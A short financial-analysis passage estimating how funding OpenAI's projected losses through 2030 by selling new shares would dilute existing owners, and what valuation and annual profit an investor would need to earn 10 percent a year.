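Losses reduce the value of a share mainly because someone has to fund them. Suppose an investor buys at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and wants a return of 10 percent a year for five years. The investor's stake must grow by 61 percent, so the company must be worth about $2 trillion if it issues no more shares. If OpenAI also sells $131 billion of new shares at the same valuation, enough to cover the shortfall through 2030 implied by its July forecast, existing owners' stake falls by 9.5 percent and the company must be worth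 about $2.2 trillion. At 25 times annual profit, it would have to earn about $89 billion a year, a quarter of the revenue it forecasts for 2030. Large losses hurt shareholders most when investors have already lost confidence in the company, because it must then sell new shares at a lower price. At half the valuation, existing owners would give up 17 percent.
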